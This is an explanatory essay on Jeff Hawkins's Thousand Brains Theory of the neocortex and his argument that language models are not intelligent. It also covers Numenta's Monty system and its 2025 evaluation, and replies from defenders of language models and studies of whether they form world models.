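# Jeff Hawkins's argument that language models are not intelligent

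## How Hawkins thinks the brain produces intelligence

Jeff Hawkins, an American computer designer turned brain researcher, argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are not intelligent. He thinks intelligence consists of models of the world that a brain or machine learns by moving about in it, and that language models have none. Many developers of language models expect their methods to reach general intelligence with more data and computation.

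Hawkins argues that language models work differently from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, that intelligence requires the neocortex's way of working, and that making language models larger will not make them intelligent. Each claim needs separate evidence. He bases them on his theory of the neocortex, the Thousand Brains Theory, which he presented to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the book he wrote that "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent", a line Kirkus Reviews (2020) quoted in its review.

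Hawkins began in the semiconductor industry. According to Dementia Researcher, a 1979 article by Francis Crick in *Scientific American* drew him to brain theory. Crick complained that neuroscience had a great deal of data but no theoretical framework for it. Hawkins later co-founded Palm and Handspring, which made early handheld computers and smartphones, and in 2005 he founded the research company Numenta to work on the neocortex. He still works as an engineer would, asking what the brain must be able to compute, devising a mechanism that could do it, and then searching the anatomical literature for signs of that mechanism.

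### One circuit throughout the neocortex

Hawkins starts from a proposal by the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, Mountcastle recorded from the part of the cat's neocortex that handles touch and found that vertically stacked neurons responded in similar ways. He called such a group a column. By 1978, according to the history *The life of the cortical column*, he had extended the idea to the whole neocortex. He proposed that columns everywhere process their inputs in the same way, and he saw "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". By the same reasoning, a visual region is visual because it receives signals from the eyes.

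Hawkins accepts this and adds other arguments. In people who are blind, regions that normally handle vision often take over touch or hearing. The human brain also grew quickly by evolutionary standards, which is easier to explain if evolution copied one existing element many times. And people learn skills, such as programming, that evolution cannot have prepared a special circuit for.

In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins compared a cortical column to a small grain of rice, about a millimetre across, and estimated that humans have around 150,000 of them. Each column receives input from only one small patch of skin or retina. As far as anatomists know, every column also has cells that project to movement-related parts of the brain, even in regions that textbooks call sensory.

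Mountcastle left open what the common circuit computes. Hawkins proposes that each column learns models of whole objects. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, including how things look and feel, where they are relative to each other and how they behave. This definition does not cover how the learning happens, but he also claimed that it depends on movement. To learn a new house, for example, a person has to walk through the rooms. He granted in passing that people can also learn things from a book.

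### A fingertip on a coffee cup

Suppose someone with closed eyes touches a familiar coffee cup with one fingertip. If the rim is chipped, the person notices at once, so the brain must have expected smooth glaze at that spot. It could do this only by keeping track of where the fingertip was on the cup. Hawkins infers that the column has a reference frame, a coordinate system in which it records where features lie relative to the object.

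To explain how neurons could provide a reference frame, Hawkins borrowed a solution from another part of the brain. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at a particular spot in its surroundings. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots, which *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes as a regular triangular array covering the whole space open to the animal. Because the array repeats, a group of grid cells with the same spacing (a module) can identify a location only in combination with modules that have different spacings.

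A simplified version along a line shows why. Let one module repeat every 3 steps and another every 5. Position 7 gives the pair (1, 2), the remainders after dividing 7 by 3 and by 5, and no other position from 0 to 14 gives that pair. A movement of 4 steps adds 4 to each remainder, wrapping around at 3 and 5, so the pair becomes (2, 1), the code for position 11. The animal can therefore update its location from its own movement, even in the dark, which is called path integration. Capacity grows very fast as modules are added. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ten modules with twenty positions each, which can represent about 20^10 locations, or ten trillion. Entering a different room resets the modules, so each room gets its own set of codes. Hawkins and his co-authors proposed that every cortical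 column contains cells of this type, which track the location of a patch of skin on a cup as grid cells track a rat's location in a room.

*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the circuit. In this account, when a fingertip rests on the side of a cup, the feature it senses, a smooth curve, reaches layer 4 of the column. (Anatomists traditionally divide the neocortex into six layers.) Layer 6 represents the fingertip's location on the cup, and two-way connections between the layers let the column store the feature at that location. When the finger slides upward, layer 6 receives information about the movement and updates the location to match. The column then predicts the feature it has learned at the new location, which here is the cup's rounded lip. If the finger meets a chip instead, the prediction fails, attention goes to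 the spot, and the column revises its model. Throughout, a steady pattern of activity in layer 3 represents the cup.

Prediction therefore serves mainly to correct the model. Hawkins told Fridman that prediction is an inherent property of the model rather than its goal, and that the brain uses it to find the model's errors. He thinks most predictions occur inside single neurons, as small spikes that never leave the cell. A neuron primed this way fires a few milliseconds earlier and suppresses its neighbours, so the same input produces different activity depending on the column's prediction.

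Recognising an unknown object uses the same cycle. Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, built a two-layer simulation in which a sensed feature calls up every learned location that fits it, and each movement then updates those locations. A finger touching a smooth curve might be on a cup, a bowl or a jar. If it then moves and touches a handle, that rules out the bowl and the jar. The arrangement of the features identifies the cup, because the same curve and handle in different relative positions would make a different object.

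### Voting

One finger needs several movements to identify the cup, but a whole hand can often do it in one grasp. Hawkins explains the difference by voting, in which columns settle on one interpretation through long-range connections. If the thumb's column has narrowed the object down to a cup, a bowl or a jar, and the index finger's column to a cup or a jug, only the cup fits both. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) simulated this in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, and links between neighbouring columns sped up recognition.

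The columns exchange only hypotheses about the object. One finger's location and sensation would be of no use to another finger, but all the fingers are touching the same cup. The same links can join touch to vision, and Hawkins points to known connections between the first visual, auditory and touch regions. These connections are hard to explain if those regions detect only simple edges and tones, because seeing a particular edge does not reliably go with feeling a particular sensation.

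Hawkins also uses voting to answer an old objection from vision researchers, who told him that vision does not need movement because people can recognise a picture flashed too briefly for their eyes to move. He replies that people first learned the objects through movement, and that many columns, each with a fragment of the picture, can then vote on what it shows. This reply makes the theory harder to refute with experiments on recognition, so a good test would have to examine learning.

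Hawkins and his co-authors hold that hundreds, probably thousands, of cortical columns each contain a model of an object such as a cup, which is why the theory is called the Thousand Brains Theory. In the usual textbook account, by contrast, early regions detect edges, later ones combine the edges into shapes, and complete objects appear only near the top of the hierarchy.

That did not explain what the connections up and down the hierarchy are for, and the 2025 paper (revised in August 2026) extends the theory to them. Suppose the cup has a logo on it. A column in a lower region recognises the logo while a column in a higher region recognises the cup, and the links between them record which part of the logo goes with which part of the cup. In 2019 the team had thought that a single fixed shift from cup coordinates to logo coordinates would be enough. That fails for a logo that bends in the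 middle or grows towards one end, so the newer version learns the relation location by location. The paper also proposes a role for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which almost all sensory signals pass. When a fingertip turns on the spot, the pattern on the skin rotates although the cup has not changed, and the proposal is that the thalamus rotates the signal back before it reaches the column. The researchers have not yet tested the part about objects made up of other objects in a computer model.

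### From cups to mathematics

If Mountcastle is right that the regions that handle language and abstract thought contain the same circuit as those that handle touch, then on Hawkins's theory they should also store what they know in reference frames. A historian might arrange events on a map or along a timeline. Hawkins suggests that mathematical concepts occupy locations and that operations are movements between them. On this view, someone who knows the Fourier transform, which re-expresses a signal as a sum of waves, knows what they will find at the location it leads to, much as a person moving a finger expects to feel the rim. Viviane Clay directs the Thousand Brains Project, the non-profit that develops software from the theory. She similarly treats grammar as the positions of words relative to one another. The meaning of a word would come from links to models that other columns have built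 through sight, sound and touch.

Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that he has only parts of the answer here, though he was confident that the rest would follow. The gap is large. For the cup, he can specify the coordinates, the movement and the signal that updates the location. For mathematics, nobody has said what the axes of the space are, or what serves as the motor signal when someone applies a transform. Hawkins infers similar function from similar anatomy, but similar wiring might support more than one kind of computation. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), which describes an early version of the project's software, Monty, lists language and abstract concepts among the abilities the designers keep in mind.

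The neuroscientist Tali Sharot made much the same criticism of the book in her *New York Times* review (2021). She wrote that the theory had yet to be tested empirically and that Hawkins spent little time on how it could account for language and thought. He has since conceded the point about abstract thought. His group has also published simulations showing that the mechanism could work, but they don't show that the brain uses it.

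### What neuroscience has established

Grid cells and place cells are well documented in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Broad similarities in circuitry across the neocortex are also well supported. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* collects evidence of modular organisation in animals as distantly related as cats and platypuses. Hawkins's claims that every column models complete objects and that all knowledge is stored in reference frames are conjecture.

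The evidence for the conjecture is growing but indirect. Several groups have reported grid-like activity in the neocortex, some of it while people reasoned about social hierarchies, the kind of abstract space Hawkins has in mind. The closest match so far comes from a 2025 brain study by Yu and co-workers. They found grid-like responses in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, that encoded where coloured circles lay within a larger object, but nobody knows which layer the activity came from. In *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) are sympathetic to the idea that such responses are universal, but they call their own account speculative and say the function of these responses outside the hippocampal area remains elusive.

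Hawkins has sounded more certain in conversation than in print. On the podcast he said that researchers had found equivalents of grid and place cells everywhere they had looked in the cortex. But in the appendix to *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, he and his colleagues concede that "there remains no conclusive evidence of object-centric reference frames in all cortical columns". They add that a failure to find grid-like cells would not disprove their main conjectures, because the neocortex might build its reference frames some other way. They propose a sharper test using cells in the first visual region that respond to an edge only at particular places on an object. If the theory is right, such a cell should keep firing when a familiar object is rotated, even though the edge now falls on the retina at a different angle.

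Haueis and Margulies (2026), a philosopher and a neuroscientist, raise a more basic objection in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. They argue that the column has failed for seven decades as a candidate for the universal building block of the neocortex. Stained sections show no boundaries between columns. Many areas are not organised in columns; in the primary auditory cortex, for instance, maps of sound features often do not extend through all the layers. Columns also vary between species and individuals with no obvious effect on ability. Rats lack the columns for edge orientation that many mammals have, although their neurons are highly selective for orientation, and about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes.

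Hawkins's group had partly anticipated this. In 2019, Hawkins and colleagues wrote that a column is "not a physically demarked entity" but a convenient term, and that its size could vary by species and region. On the podcast he added that evolution adjusts the common circuit from place to place, and that he looks for what the places share. This explains the missing boundaries, but it makes 150,000 a rough division of the sheet rather than a count of things anyone has found. It is a weaker answer to the variation. Haueis and Margulies discuss a possible replacement for the column, the canonical microcircuit, which is a repeated wiring pattern with no fixed edges. Hawkins could probably accept that, but he would still have to show that a small patch of such wiring learns whole cups by itself, which nobody has observed.

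### How a language model learns

A language model learns without a fingertip or a cup. Its developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token:

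loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

If the text reads "she drank her coffee from a" and the next word is "cup", a model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the training program moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Many current models also learn from images, and many can operate software. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and the model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

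Scaling means improving a language model with more data, more computation and more parameters. Researchers have found that the loss falls roughly as a power law as these inputs grow, so each further reduction takes a multiple of what the previous one took. Developers can therefore forecast a model's loss before they pay to train it, but they can't tell from that forecast alone which abilities a lower loss will bring. Hawkins rejects the expectation that general intelligence will be among them.

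## Why Hawkins says language models are not intelligent

Hawkins doubted that AI research was heading towards intelligence long before ChatGPT existed. In *Neuroscientist and tech entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins claims he’s figured out how intelligence works*, a March 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, he dated the doubt to about 1980 and said he had kept it through every later phase of the field. He has since made his case in a book, interviews, an essay and forum posts. At its strongest, it runs as follows:

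1. Whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works inside. Good performance does not settle the matter.
2. Brains are the only things that everyone agrees are intelligent. They learn by sensing and moving, and they store what they learn in reference frames.
3. These features let a brain test its beliefs, find out things nobody has told it, and learn from little experience.
4. A language model takes in text and learns which tokens go together. It has no sensors, does not move and has no reference frames.
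5. More data, computation and parameters make the model better at this but leave its way of learning unchanged.

Hawkins concludes that language models are not intelligent and that larger ones will not be either. This conclusion is about what kind of system they are, so it doesn't imply that their abilities will stop growing, though Hawkins sometimes argues for that as well. He accepts that a machine may not have to replicate the brain exactly to be intelligent. But he still has to show that intelligence depends on sensing, moving and reference frames in the way he claims, because otherwise the brain could be one of several ways to be intelligent.

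### Toasters and laptops

In a 2025 thread on his project's forum, *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, Hawkins explained why he looks inside the system. He agreed with the AI researcher François Chollet that specific tasks are a poor measure of intelligence. He also thought "the ability to learn" was too fuzzy a definition, because many different types of system could meet it, though not consistently.

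Hawkins expects people to classify machines as intelligent in much the same way they classify them as computers. His toaster and his laptop both contain a computer, he wrote, although they can do very different things. Each computer has a processor and a memory that it can read and write, and each is a universal Turing machine, which means that with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation. Similarly, an intelligent machine could be small and limited or superhuman, but it would have to sense the world directly, move its sensors to learn, act on the world to reach goals, and represent knowledge in reference frames.

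This criterion is stricter than the definition he gave Lex Fridman in 2021, which left open how the learning happens. A language model that only reads and writes text fails the 2025 criterion, whatever it can do. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the criterion is a good one. The toaster example doesn't show that it is, only that people sometimes classify machines by how they work inside. People have a good reason to do this with computers, because they can infer from a computer's universality what it could do in principle. Hawkins needs a comparable reason to judge intelligence by internal workings, and he gave one in a November 2024 essay for the magazine Fast Company.

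### Purple dogs and life on Mars

The essay, *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, is a reply to the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that achievements such as "the discovery of all of physics" would become commonplace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that AI could soon do in five to ten years what would take unaided humans fifty to a hundred. Hawkins called Altman's claims absurd because discovering all of physics, if it is possible, would take decades or centuries of building experiments, some in space.

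Hawkins divided any learning system into the data it learns from, the model it forms and the output it produces. He argued that AI researchers have judged progress by output, such as winning at chess or Go, labelling images or translating, but that understanding what a system will be able to do later, why it fails or what risks it carries requires looking at its data and model. ChatGPT learns from text and forms a model of language. Hawkins argued that two failings follow from this.

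Hawkins argues that a language model cannot check its beliefs against the world. If someone writes that all dogs have purple fur, a reader can go and look at some dogs, but ChatGPT has only the text it learned from. It may learn from other text that contradicts the claim, but on Hawkins's account it cannot settle the dispute by observation. A brain tests its model of the world whenever the body moves. Hawkins therefore thinks that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers, on which language models depend) is inherently prone to false beliefs.

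Hawkins also argues that a language model cannot find knowledge that nobody has collected. A model trained on every scientific paper could not determine whether there is life on Mars, because someone or something has to go there and look. He anticipated a possible counterexample in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its molecular sequence. He allowed that AlphaFold does make discoveries, but it learned from the curated results of thousands of experiments that people designed and ran, so its answers were in some sense already in the data. He thinks most scientific discoveries require data that does not exist yet.

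The point about Mars is hard to dispute for a model that can only read. It applies to much of science, though not to mathematics, where a proof needs no new observations. Both failings come from a lack of contact with the world and have little to do with reference frames. A deep learning system with a camera and a robot arm could look at dogs, and one that controlled a rover could look for life on Mars. The essay is therefore a better argument for sensing and acting than for Hawkins's theory of how brains store knowledge.

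### From the 2021 book to 2026

Hawkins made the core of this argument in chapter 8 of *A Thousand Brains*, "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". The book came out more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, and Hawkins was criticizing deep learning in general. One reader's notes on the book, *Attributes of general intelligence*, list some of what Hawkins thought a machine would need to be intelligent: continuous learning, because the world keeps changing; many models that coordinate by voting; and knowledge stored in reference frames.

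In *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, a 2023 interview with Sima for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Hawkins said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and can only play back text based on what people have written. He saw no fundamentally new algorithm behind them and attributed their progress mostly to very large datasets. He also said that without the ability to move and interact with the world, ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do". This goes further than saying ChatGPT is not intelligent, because it predicts a limit on its performance. The prediction is difficult to check because he didn't name a task beyond that limit.

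In early 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins and Viviane Clay put more emphasis on how much data each kind of system needs. Hawkins said that structured knowledge lets a person learn a new tool from a few sensory experiences without forgetting the old ones. Clay gave a technical reason why deep learning struggles to do the same. Its training methods assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed source, so developers can shuffle a large dataset and show it to the network many times. An animal has to learn from its experiences in the order they come. What it does now determines what it senses next, and similar experiences arrive in long runs.

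Jim Rutt, the host, proposed a test in which a machine gets only as much driving data as a seventeen-year-old of slightly below average intelligence has ever watched, plus two weeks of practice, and must then drive without being a menace. Clay agreed that deep networks were not the solution. The test is harsher on the machine than it may seem, because the teenager also has seventeen years of seeing, walking and handling things that aren't in the driving data. But unlike the purple dogs, the test is relevant to reference frames, because the way a system stores knowledge could plausibly explain why it needs far less experience than another to learn the same thing.

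Hawkins returned to the example of Mars in that interview, this time describing robots building a habitat for people. If a robot's tool broke and it had no screwdriver, it would have to notice that another object was the right shape to use as one, then try it. He thinks people do this by recognising part of an unfamiliar object and expecting it to behave as that part did elsewhere. He did not think deep learning could control such robots. He thinks it works well where there is plenty of data and someone already knows what the answers should be.

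His position has changed little since. In *2026 and Beyond*, a December 2025 talk for the Thousand Brains Project, he listed the principles to follow: sensorimotor learning, structured models, a distributed architecture, continuous learning, low power use and small amounts of training data. In February 2026 he explained on the BBC's *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* why his approach could produce models that understand the world more as people do. The programme also interviewed Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI who regards language models as a hack.

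This consistency is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary scientific claim, because if output is no evidence of intelligence, no improvement in what language models can do will count against Hawkins's view that they are not intelligent. His claims about what they will never be able to do, however, can turn out false.

### His concession and his forecast

Hawkins does not dismiss language models. In the Jiemian interview he said that Numenta had developed technology to make them cheaper to run and reduce their energy use. The 2024 essay says they may even outperform people at language. It argues that language came late in evolution and our brains did not evolve for it, so we may not be especially good at it. A system designed to model language could then outperform us "in the same way that calculators can outperform us at math". The comparison suits his argument because nobody thinks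 calculators are intelligent for outperforming us, but a calculator does one narrow thing, whereas people use language to reason about nearly everything.

Hawkins predicted that sensorimotor AI would replace deep learning as the central technology of the field, though deep learning would still be used for specific tasks. He reasoned that most of what people want from intelligent machines involves acting in the world. An assistant would have to cook, clean and run errands, and scientific progress requires making and using tools. He admitted that few people shared this view, and he gave no date for the change.

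Developers of deep learning want to build such machines too. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-wrote, describes how leading robotics groups take networks trained on internet-scale data and adapt them to control robots. The paper says that, as of September 2025, this method still could not give robots human-like sensorimotor abilities. So the forecast depends on the adapted networks falling short and on a system like Hawkins's doing better.

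### How Monty recognises an object

Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, is the attempt to build that system. Its basic part is the learning module, a software counterpart of a cortical column. A sensor module senses a small patch of an object and reports the patch's location, the tilt and curvature of its surface, and optionally its colour. During learning, the learning module stores each report at the matching location in a three-dimensional coordinate system for that object. It stores each point in one step, whereas a neural network adjusts all its parameters a little at a time.

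To recognise something, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one is a guess about which object this is, which way it is turned and where on it the sensor now rests, together with a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

R is the hypothesized rotation of the object, and its inverse, R⁻¹, converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Suppose the sensor is on the handle of a spoon, 10 centimetres from the end, and moves 5 centimetres to the right. If the bowl points right, the sensor should now be 15 centimetres from the end, perhaps where the bowl begins. If the bowl points left, the sensor should be 5 centimetres from the end, still on the handle. The module compares what it senses with what it has stored near each of those locations and changes the scores.

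A surface of the right shape raises a hypothesis's score and one of the wrong shape lowers it. A matching colour can also raise the score, but the wrong colour never lowers it. Monty relies on shape, as human vision does. Leadholm and colleagues present this as a similarity between the two, but they built some of Monty's reliance on shape into the scoring rule. The module stops when its best hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or when it reaches a step limit, such as 500.

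Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. It lines up its two leading candidates in a shared space and finds the point on the likelier one that is farthest from any point on the other. In one trial the sensor was on the handle of a spoon, which felt much like a fork's, and Monty moved it to the other end, where the two differ. When there are several modules, each uses the distance between its sensor and its neighbour's to work out where the neighbour's sensor should be on the object, and sends that location as a vote. The neighbour then gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit. Two modules can therefore agree on a spoon only if the spoon-like parts they have found are in the right places.

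Monty follows the theory's principles but not its biology. It uses ordinary x, y and z coordinates in place of grid cells, and its makers did not aim for biological realism at that level. If Monty works well, that is evidence that reference frames are useful in engineering, but little evidence that the neocortex has them.

### The 2025 evaluation

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects from the standard YCB collection. They trained it on each object in 14 rotations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and supplied the object's identity and rotation each time. In the tests, Monty had to infer both.

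| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor data | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would give 1.3 per cent. The result with blue objects is perhaps the most impressive, because many household objects are hard to tell apart by shape alone. Voting reduced the number of steps Monty needed and left accuracy about the same. Choosing where to look helped only a little. In a version of Monty that already followed edges and curves with its sensor, it reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28 and raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent.

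The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that process images with much the same architecture as a language model. They trained one from scratch. They took another that had already learned from 14 million images and trained it further on the household objects. To make the comparison fair, they fixed Monty's sensor in one place so that it could only turn, and they added no noise. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent and the network trained from scratch about 30 per cent, even though it went through its training images 75 times. When that network was limited to one pass, as Monty was, it did barely better than chance. The pre-trained network learned to name the objects about as efficiently as Monty did, but it was much worse at working out their rotation.

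The researchers also taught the objects one at a time, and after each one they tested on all the objects learned so far. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects. The pre-trained transformer overwrote what it had learned earlier, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting. Monty avoids this partly by creating a new coordinate system for each object, so its memory keeps growing. At the end, though, it held about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million parameters.

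The largest difference was in the amount of computation. Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn than the pre-trained transformer. However, nearly all of the transformer's operations came from its earlier training on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories, while Monty learned 77 objects. Monty also compared well in the computation needed for recognition, but that amount rises in proportion to the number of objects it knows, which would become a serious problem for a system with anything like a person's knowledge. Leadholm and colleagues propose addressing this by merging models over time and reusing parts.

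These results support the claim that a system with movement and reference frames can learn the shapes of things from very little data. But the task suits Monty, which receives exact three-dimensional positions and has the geometry of rotation built in. The researchers say they did not mainly aim to show that Monty beats every other learning system. And since they did not test a language model, the evaluation can't show whether language models are intelligent or whether scaling them will stall.

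### What Monty cannot do yet

The evaluation used only stationary objects. It did not require Monty to recognise objects made up of other objects, change its surroundings, or learn without labels, although Monty's designers intend it to learn that way. The gap for moving objects is partly theoretical. The project's document *Object Behaviors* explains that the Thousand Brains Theory so far covers only the static structure of the world, and proposes extending it to things like a stapler that opens or a traffic light that changes colour.

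Work on these gaps continued into 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), published in April, reports that the team spent the first quarter debugging and improving the way Monty models objects made of other objects. The team had also completed a research prototype of a sensor module for two-dimensional input and had a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a program that simulates physical forces. Abstract thought is further off, and the robot that repairs its own tools on Mars is still a thought experiment. In an undated forum reply in *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, Leadholm wrote that the team had not yet reached the stage of stacking large numbers of learning modules to represent abstract concepts.

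## Replies from defenders of language models, and the evidence

Few defenders of language models have answered Hawkins by name, and most were arguing with other people who hold similar views. The closest to a direct debate is Microsoft Research's podcast episode *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (23 March 2026), though Hawkins does not appear in it. Subutai Ahmad, the chief technology officer of Numenta, made the case for the brain, and Nicolò Fusi, a Microsoft researcher, made the case for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The host, Doug Burger, manages Fusi and has discussed the brain with Ahmad for years.

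Ahmad and Fusi barely disagreed about how transformers and the brain work. Ahmad said that a transformer processes its input layer by layer into a single representation, from which it predicts the next token, while each column in the brain has its own representation. The brain also learns by adding and dropping connections. He cited a study of adult mice in which about 30 per cent of the synapses in one area disappeared every four days while new ones formed.

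Ahmad and Fusi differed more over efficiency. Ahmad estimated that the neocortex runs about 70 trillion synapses on 12 watts, and that a model with as many parameters would need about a megawatt. Fusi was uneasy about comparing them by power use because they do such different work. If someone gives a transformer a password and then the whole of the *Odyssey*, it can still produce the password, which most people could not.

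### What counts as intelligence

Fusi counts a system as intelligent if it can achieve its objectives in a variety of environments. He thinks language models already meet that standard, though in a "jagged" way, because they can prove difficult theorems and still fail at simple tasks. Ahmad called them savants. He said they are not intelligent in the way a three-year-old is, because a three-year-old is curious, learns constantly and can learn almost anything. Ahmad's criterion is easier to test than the one Hawkins set out in 2025, because it concerns what the child can do rather than how its brain is organised.

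Fusi also holds that intelligence is compression, meaning the ability to find short explanations for complicated things. He measures it by adding two lengths:

description length = length of the training program + Σ −log₂ p(next token | preceding tokens)

Fusi's measure is a sum over every token in the model's training, including the early ones it predicts badly. A model that learns a pattern from ten examples therefore scores better than one that needs ten thousand, even if they end up equally accurate. So the measure penalises the heavy data use that Hawkins criticises, without reference to brains. However, it does not obviously account for a learner that chooses its own data, which is what Hawkins cares about most.

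In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that it does, writing that "The evidence is clear". Their evidence was behaviour, including success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. He objected partly that benchmarks are too narrow, which broader tests could fix. He also objected that an approximation of intelligence is different from the real thing. No test of performance could answer this second objection, which is closer to Hawkins's argument.

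Even if brains work as Hawkins describes, he still has to show that intelligence must work that way. The blogger Sean Pedersen, who reviewed Hawkins's book in December 2025, objected that crows and octopuses are clever without cortical columns. He suggested looking for what the brains of all clever animals have in common. He then made his objection less clear by saying, without citing a study, that crows and octopuses have columnar brains of their own. Still, neither animal has a neocortex, so intelligence can't require one.

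Hawkins can give up that claim without much damage to his argument. He requires sensing, moving, acting towards goals and reference frames. A crow plainly does the first three, but whether it stores its knowledge of a tool in a reference frame is an open question. Animals can't show that movement is necessary for intelligence, because the less intelligent ones move too and there is no motionless animal to compare them with. A language model is a rare candidate for intelligence that did not learn by moving, so ruling it out by definition would discard the best test case available. It is more useful to ask whether its way of learning leaves it without something that matters.

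### Whether predicting text produces a world model

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that led to it. For example, if a report describes two cars, their speeds and a wet road, a reader who understands braking can continue it more accurately than one who only knows which words tend to follow "skidded". Since training rewards accuracy, it should push a model towards representing braking. Sutskever also denied that such a model could at best match the people it learned from. If asked what a person of great insight would do, it might extrapolate from ordinary people to an answer none of them would give.

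This argument is about world models and does not claim that scaling will be enough. In the same interview, Sutskever expected the current approach to go very far but thought it probably wouldn't be the final form of general AI. The forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* interprets his later comments as undermining the case that scaling language models will lead to general AI. One can therefore accept his reply to Hawkins about world models and still share Hawkins's doubts about scaling.

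The argument explains why a world model would help a language model. Whether training produces one is an empirical question, and Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found an example. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a four-by-four grid, took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, and wrote down each word they landed on. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without mentioning a grid. Then they averaged the model's internal activity for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Once the list was long enough, the plotted words formed the shape of the grid. When the researchers used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the model's early layers, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in later layers, matching their positions on the ring.

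To measure the effect, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the model's internal vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. Simple copying from earlier in the list could not explain how the accuracy rose. People who see random walks through a set of pictures form a comparable map in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, where grid cells were first found.

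In 2022 Whittington, Warren and Behrens had already shown that a transformer can develop units that behave like place and grid cells. However, their network received information about movement and used it to update its estimate of its position, much as Hawkins would recommend, whereas Llama received only a record of a walk it had not taken.

A map is a reference frame in Hawkins's sense only if the system can use it to predict what it will find after a move. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They reproduced the maps in four open models, then gave each model a few examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", using only the words, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid the models were right about 40 per cent of the time, and they generally did poorly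 elsewhere. When the researchers spelled out each word's coordinates, some models passed 75 per cent on the same grid. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps were largely "inert", meaning that they were present inside the model but unavailable for the task.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were written out, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. So they could use a map they were given but had trouble building a usable one from a walk. In Hawkins's theory, a cortical column builds a map this way whenever a finger moves over a cup. I would not generalise far from this to current models, which are considerably stronger.

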